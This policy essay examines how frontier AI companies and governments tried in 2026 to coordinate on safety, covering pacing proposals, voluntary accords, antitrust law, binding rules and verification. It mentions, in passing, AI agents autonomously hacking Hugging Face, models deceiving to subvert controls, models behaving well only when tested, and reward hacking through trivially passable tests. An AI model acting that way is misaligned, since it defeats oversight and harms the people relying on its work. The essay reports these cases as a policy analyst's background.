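Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how far such offers could go. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Earlier in the week of the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. These events made what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call the shared downside more vivid.

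Amodei proposed three steps, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning with agreements that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

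Anthropic took the first step, letting evaluators in, immediately and alone, but left limits on progress to joint action. This fits the risks of acting alone. A company loses little if it lets evaluators in and its rivals don't, but it could lose a great deal if it slows down and they don't.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the rivals answered within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

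These endorsements were useful to anybody who doubted that the other companies wanted to slow down, but they were weak evidence of what the companies would do. A company facing prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains the most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't, so it would have endorsed the essay just as warmly. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that favoured them.

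Amodei's proposal also had a condition that no American company could meet. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because projects there would otherwise pull ahead. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was similarly changing their minds. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest agreement to reach with rival governments. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

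### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
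- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Their promises do not depend on one another or on a later law, although according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

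The accord has a gap as a way of building trust, because the auditor and the committee report on a company to that company's own board. Google would not necessarily learn from them whether OpenAI was keeping its word. Regular meetings might help, but each company would still be relying on its rivals' own accounts. The accord also covers controls but not speed, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race. Still, six companies accepted the same four layers on the same day, which a safety framework can't achieve alone.

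### The Paris Call

More promises followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, researchers and companies in Paris. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is broader and vaguer than the accord. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies promised to share warnings about serious incidents, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

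Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signers nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes a Chinese developer.

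The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Its strictest promise is to comply with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which adds little in countries without such standards. The developers did acknowledge the danger that people could remove safeguards from open-weight models. Hugging Face's signature matters here because it distributes many of these models.

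Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Washington and Paris documents. Google and Meta signed only the Washington one, and Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba signed neither. The companies with the weakest safeguards had therefore promised the least. A promise by Anthropic or OpenAI that depended on every serious rival joining would still not have come into force.

### The charge against Anthropic and its delay

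On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

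Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

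None of these measures depended on what rivals did. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the autumn of 2026, Google's public models trailed Anthropic's by roughly six weeks.

The effect on safety is probably much smaller than the figure suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. In the model, that would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, presumably because it interrupts how each AI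 model speeds up work on the next.

The delay may hold up a product for six weeks but put off the danger by only three days. That is a poor result if the aim is to give the world more time, but the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model from theft. It also shows rivals that Anthropic will accept some loss without waiting for them.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader asked whether the pause was real or Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that blatant. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing how Anthropic uses its computers, and rivals in a joint pause would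 have the same trouble checking on each other.

Anthropic defends its wider strategy by arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company at the frontier lowers it. Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

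Another LessWrong reader illustrated this position with numbers: if the chance of things going well is about 80% when Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% when somebody else does, Anthropic would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains how a company can ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. But OpenAI could make the same calculation with the names reversed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the race to the top also speeds up the AI race, which isn't worth it if the safety practices that rivals copy are inadequate.

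The critics are right that Anthropic no longer makes the promise that would matter most if its rivals kept developing advanced AI. A delay that a company hasn't promised is still welcome, but nobody can count on it in advance.

### Whether companies keep their promises

How much a company should trust its rivals depends on their records, which are mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was only 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rely on public information, so a company that kept its excellent security private would have scored badly, but security that rivals can't see would do little to help them decide whether to trust that company.

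The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices more generally. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers) got grades in the D range. No company got above a D for its plans to control systems far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades reflect what reviewers think companies should do, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

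Individual cases are easier to judge. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working to align superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, but Google said it was honouring them. OpenAI's 2026 pilot with outside evaluators also fell short of Altman's pledge.

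Companies seem to be best at keeping promises that require few resources and are easy to check, such as publishing a framework. They are worse at keeping promises that take computing power away from products or that outsiders can't verify. A pause has both problems. Scorecards also tend to miss cases where a company changes a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause.

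Given this record, a company would struggle to be 89% sure of each of five rivals. Outside evaluations could increase its confidence more than further declarations would, as long as rivals can learn the results.

### Competition law

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", normally including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

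Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
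| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Some, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies commit to one another | High, because a court may condemn it automatically |

Notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing those who cheat solve the assurance problem, but these steps also create the legal problem because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

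Companies might not be able to defend the pause in court by arguing that it was for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy.

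Companies that coordinate to slow AI development risk being sued. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had done this, possibly harming paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse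 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of agreements between AI companies to develop more slowly. Companies that can lawfully make such agreements can also spend less on research while charging the same prices, and the public would find it hard to tell this from caution. This risk is a reason to attach conditions to any exemption from competition law, but it doesn't show that a joint pause would be harmful.

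Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. One expert wanted prompt answers to such requests and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to legislation because regulators can withdraw guidance once it is out of date.

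Felstead also favours a narrow mechanism over a general exemption. Felstead suggests that new guidelines on cooperation between competitors should explain when courts would weigh a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into such guidelines. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but customers and states could still sue.

Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to adopting a safety method than to a pause. No company needs a rival's permission to install a classifier or give an evaluator access, and Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Companies can also develop common technical standards through a standards body, and courts would normally judge that work by weighing its benefits against its harms. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,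 argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

Antitrust law causes the most trouble when the alignment tax is a delay that each company will accept only if its rivals are bound to accept it too. Felstead's cleanest solution for that case is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another.

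## Standards and laws that put the cost on every developer

A statute requiring every developer to stop at the same level of danger would solve the antitrust problem. It would also remove a commercial reason for skipping safety work, since no company could undercut its rivals by avoiding an expense they all have to bear.

Suppose six developers sell equally good models at the same price, and adopting a safety method raises a developer's price by 10%. Suppose also that customers switch readily, so that each developer's market share is proportional to 1/p⁶, where p is its price.

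| Developers that adopt the method | Change in each adopter's sales | Change in each non-adopter's sales |
|---|---|---|
| One | −39% | +8% |
| Five | −11% | +57% |
| Six | 0% | – |

In practice, sales would fall slightly in the last case, because a few customers would stop using AI if every price rose. A law that covers only five of the six developers still protects those five fairly well, because each loses 11% of its sales instead of 39%. But it makes staying outside the law much more profitable for the sixth.

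The same reasoning applies to delay. As in Gan's model, a wait that every developer has to accept doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

A common rule works only if companies don't gain from breaking it. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 12 if it skips the safety method while its rival adopts it, and 10 if both adopt it. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 8 to outweigh the gain of 2.

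### What a rule can require

| What the rule requires | Example | What happens when methods change |
|---|---|---|
| A named method | Developers must run classifiers on their models' answers | The rule is out of date until lawmakers amend it |
| A result | A model must resist 95% of a standard set of attacks | Developers can switch methods, but testers need new attacks |
| Disclosure | Developers must publish their safety methods and test results | Developers describe the new methods instead |
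| Liability after harm | A developer must compensate the people its model injures | Courts can consider what a careful developer would have done at the time |

Legislatures can't keep up with safety methods that change every few months, so it is risky for a law to require a specific one. If a law passed in early 2025 had required Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, developers would have had to keep running them even after Anthropic built a more efficient replacement. A law that required certain results instead of a method would have let them switch at once.

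Rules about results suit dangers that people can test for. For example, an inspector can count how often a model helps someone make a nerve agent. But nobody has a dependable test for hidden goals, and a rule that required good scores on today's tests might favour models that behave well only when they detect a test.

Disclosure rules go out of date more slowly, but a company can comply with one by announcing that it does very little about safety. These rules change behaviour only if customers, journalists, employees or lawmakers react to what companies disclose.

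Liability doesn't require lawmakers to predict anything, but it takes effect after the harm. Victims have to trace the harm to a particular model, and its developer has to be able to pay. Both conditions are more likely to be met after an ordinary accident than after a catastrophe, which is why Tan would make developers post collateral in advance. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI systems win damages from developers.

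Lawmakers can also write a general duty into the statute and let an agency update the tests. This is probably the best way to keep a rule about results current, but it gives officials a lot of discretion, which some members of Congress dislike.

### The three-point seat belt

Cars already had simpler seat belts when Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed one that holds both the chest and the hips. Volvo began selling cars with it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

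| Date | Event | Belt use |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo sells the first cars with three-point belts | |
| 1968 | US rules require lap and shoulder belts in the front of most new cars | |
| 1970 | The Australian state of Victoria makes people wear belts, the first place to do so | |
| 1983 | Britain makes people in front seats wear belts | From about 40% to over 90% in Britain |
| 1984 | New York passes the first such law in the United States | About 14% in the United States |
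| 1990 | Most American states have similar laws | 49% in the United States |
| 2022 | Only New Hampshire has no such law for adults | About 92% in the United States |

Opening the seat-belt patent removed the licence fee, but manufacturers still had to pay for the parts and persuade people to wear the belts. More than 15 years after American cars had to have front belts, only about one person in seven wore them. In Britain, use more than doubled within weeks of its law requiring people to wear them. American use rose more slowly, and advertising and changing habits probably account for part of the rise.

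Regulators can also go too far. In 1974, US rules led manufacturers to sell cars that would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement the same year.

The comparison between seat belts and AI has limits. A seat belt mainly protects its wearer, while an alignment method protects many people who never chose the model, so developers have even less reason than drivers to adopt safety measures voluntarily. Seat belts also save lives in proportion to how many people wear them, but if one misaligned system can cause a global catastrophe, 92% adoption of an alignment method could leave most of the danger in place.

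Cars are also much easier to inspect. A police officer can see a seat belt through the window, engineers can crash the same model of car repeatedly, and the belt's basic design has hardly changed since 1959. AI regulators would need to check methods that they can't see from outside and that may be obsolete within a year. They would also have to act in less than 25 years.

### The rules in force

Several governments have binding rules for AI developers. The table shows the main ones as of December 2026, including a New York law that takes effect in January 2027.

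| Rule | Developers it covers | Duties relevant to misalignment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
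| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, for models developed or used in New York | Much the same, with faster reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Those that offer services to the public in mainland China | None specifically about hidden goals | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some paperwork but not from these duties.

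Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess, including loss of control. They also have to consider whether a model tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. A company should proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria.

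The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't include Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek.

Companies that don't sign the code must still follow the law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. This makes the code stronger than the White House Accord or the Paris Call, which bind at most their signers.

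The AI Act still does not fully cover the takeover scenarios. Its duties apply mainly when a developer offers a model in the EU, so a company that keeps its strongest system private and uses it for research may be largely exempt.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. This requirement comes closer to addressing misalignment directly than most AI laws do.

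Developers also have to report serious incidents. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists four kinds, including a loss of control that injures someone and a model using deception to subvert its controls in a way that shows increased danger. Companies therefore have to tell the state about some alignment failures even if nobody is hurt.

The duty to comply with its own framework makes a company's promises legally binding. This should make promises harder to abandon, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company with a vague framework has little to violate, and one that wants to drop a costly safeguard may be able to amend its framework first.

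California's $1 million fine is small for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A scandal might hurt the company more, but the fine alone won't make it accept a six-week delay. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

New York's law started out stronger. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire independent auditors every year. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped both provisions. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

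The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers will also have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and contribute to its expenses. The office can add reporting requirements without new legislation, which should help it keep up with new methods.

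The amendments also removed a clause that covered models distilled from frontier models, even if their training took less computing. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs could produce a dangerous model while staying below the 10²⁶ threshold, and a developer that gives its weights away might never earn $500 million.

### China

China's binding rules show that its developers adopt safeguards when the law requires them. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must control its content, and many need a security assessment first. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

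The second target is well designed because it limits how much usefulness a company can give up to meet the first. But the content rules mostly cover politics, discrimination and other unlawful material. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law. Moonshot and Z.ai can therefore comply with strict domestic rules and still release models with weak protections against use in cyberattacks. The interim measures also exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the Chinese public.

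### Technical standards

Technical standards let lawmakers leave the details to engineers. In 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it has policies, assigns responsibility and reviews risks. The certificate covers the company's procedures but doesn't establish that any particular model is aligned.

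The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year and later added a supplement on generative AI. Both are voluntary. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, but are well behind the original schedule. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. For frontier models, the code of practice is a stopgap until such standards exist.

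A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a statute refers to it. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If NIST published a good method for detecting deceptive models, Californian developers would have to address it even without a new law, though they could do so by explaining why they had not used it.

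### Anthropic's proposals and the Senate

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that transparency was no longer enough, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block dangerous models. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover large developers with little revenue, which the state laws' revenue test can miss.

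Developers would have to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for AI's ability to automate its own development. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He said Anthropic had avoided asking for such rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so early laws might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. That worry was fair, but Anthropic also benefited from the delay because it avoided two years of regulation.

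OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger. Most of the institutions the system would need did not exist yet.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation to cover the speed of development as well. His outline had five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits are the biggest change from June. A rule that applies only at release does little about a misaligned system used inside a company, or about the fact that Gan's labs tend to race harder as safety improves.

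Congress has passed nothing of this kind. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
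- Developers would give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release.
- They would put safety plans in place and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure doesn't show how much support it had. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner intended to keep trying.

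Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted independent judges to have a role. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. But he said he was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risk.

Some Republicans supported binding rules. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment. The parties therefore disagree less about whether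 to regulate AI than about who should regulate it and what happens to state laws.

Still, on the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

Democrats won both houses in that election and take control in January 2027. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders preparing for this in October. The new majorities can hold hearings and choose which bills reach the floor. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month he signed the accord. A law looks more likely than it did in September, but it would probably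 have to override some state rules to win Republican votes.

That trade could make adoption better or worse. One federal rule with a power to block models would be stronger than several state disclosure laws. But if Congress replaced the state laws with only light duties, the common US rule would require almost nothing. Anthropic therefore opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. The Trump administration has been trying to weaken the state laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

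### Objections to common rules

Cruz and others worry that strict American rules would let China take the lead in AI. A developer could also move its research to a country with weaker rules. Laws that apply to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's do, reduce the incentive to move, because the developer would still have to comply to keep its customers there. They do nothing about a foreign developer that doesn't need those customers, or about model weights that people can download from anywhere.

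The size of this risk depends on what the rule requires. Companies are unlikely to abandon American data centres and staff to avoid publishing a report or giving a board 45 days' access. A long pause would give them a much stronger reason to leave. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner says the country can have stronger safeguards without losing to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's larger plan is international. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

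Critics also complain that rules protect large companies from competition. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Thresholds based on revenue and computing power solve much of this problem by exempting small developers, but a higher threshold also exempts more of the developers most likely to skip a safety method.

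The lobbying record doesn't fit the complaint well. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, while the industry groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Large companies don't all expect such laws to benefit them. They could still favour particular provisions that suit them, so it makes sense to ask who benefits from each one.

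A law could also lock in a poor safety method. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring results rather than particular methods, and by making an agency review its tests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an earlier bill, from July 2026, that defined frontier models by what they can do rather than by computing power. A board based at NIST would have reassessed the tests periodically. Cruz's objection to Warner's board illustrates the risk that a board able to revise its standards quickly could revise them badly, or in favour of companies that officials like. An appeal to a judge would be a reasonable check, provided a dangerous model stayed off the market during the appeal.

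The complaint that compliance turns into paperwork is the hardest to answer, because the state laws and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern documents and procedures. Audits help only if auditors have a reason to be honest. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, officials instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI law could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would hire their own evaluators, though the government would set standards for them.

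### Checking that a developer uses a safety method

To verify that a company has adopted a safety method, a regulator first has to know whether the company is running the same model that evaluators tested. Otherwise the company could submit a safer version for review and sell a faster one. Evaluators can check this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights they test and later comparing it with the weights on the company's servers.

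The next check depends on the method. For a training method, inspectors need records of the training data, the computing power used and the order of the steps. For example, to confirm that a developer used the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, inspectors could look for the documents in the training data and test the model on questions the developer hasn't seen. For a classifier, inspectors need to know what share of traffic it actually checks, including traffic from the company's internal use.

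They can estimate that share by sending requests that a working classifier would always block. If the classifier is off for a fraction f of requests, the chance that at least one of n tests gets through is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of requests reveal the gap, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding it. The test requests have to look like ordinary traffic, because a developer could otherwise program its system to recognise them and behave better. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

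Checking that the method works takes far more tests. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, an inspector can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 100,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't recognise the tests and behave better during them. Inspectors would therefore also want to read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and check records of what it did when nothing indicated a test.

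Speed limits would require a regulator to know how much computing a company uses for research, how much of that research AI systems do, and how quickly the results improve. Most of this work happens inside the company and never appears in a product, so an evaluator would need access to the company's computing records and enough technical knowledge to recognize research labeled as something else.

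## Whether the obstacle is finding the methods or getting them used

An inspector can confirm that every developer uses a safety method, but that makes people safer only if the method works. Suppose that a working method exists with probability m, and that if it does, every developer uses it with probability a. Suppose also that anything less ends in catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome is then

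m × a

If the chance of finding a working method (m) is 90% and the chance that it is then used everywhere (a) is 30%, the chance of both is 27%. Raising a by ten percentage points adds 9 points to that chance, while raising m by ten adds only 3. If m is 10% instead, raising a by ten points adds 1 point and raising m by ten adds 3. So if both are equally hard to improve, adoption matters more than discovery when people are more likely to find a working method than to use it everywhere.

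### Four situations

| Situation | Whether adoption decides the outcome | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap method exists | Yes, though most developers will probably adopt it unprompted | Reaching the last few developers |
| A costly method exists | Yes | Common rules, or research that lowers the cost |
| A method exists, but nobody can show that it works | Only partly, since everyone may adopt the wrong one | Better tests |
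| No method exists | No, unless what developers adopt is a halt | Research, and time to do it |

A method can move from one row to another as AI improves. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, described a possible example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself, and a single reward at the end covers both steps, it can learn to write tests that almost any program would pass. Shah's team instead rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and ignores what happens afterwards. Easy tests then bring the model no extra reward later, even if the overseer would not have noticed the trick.

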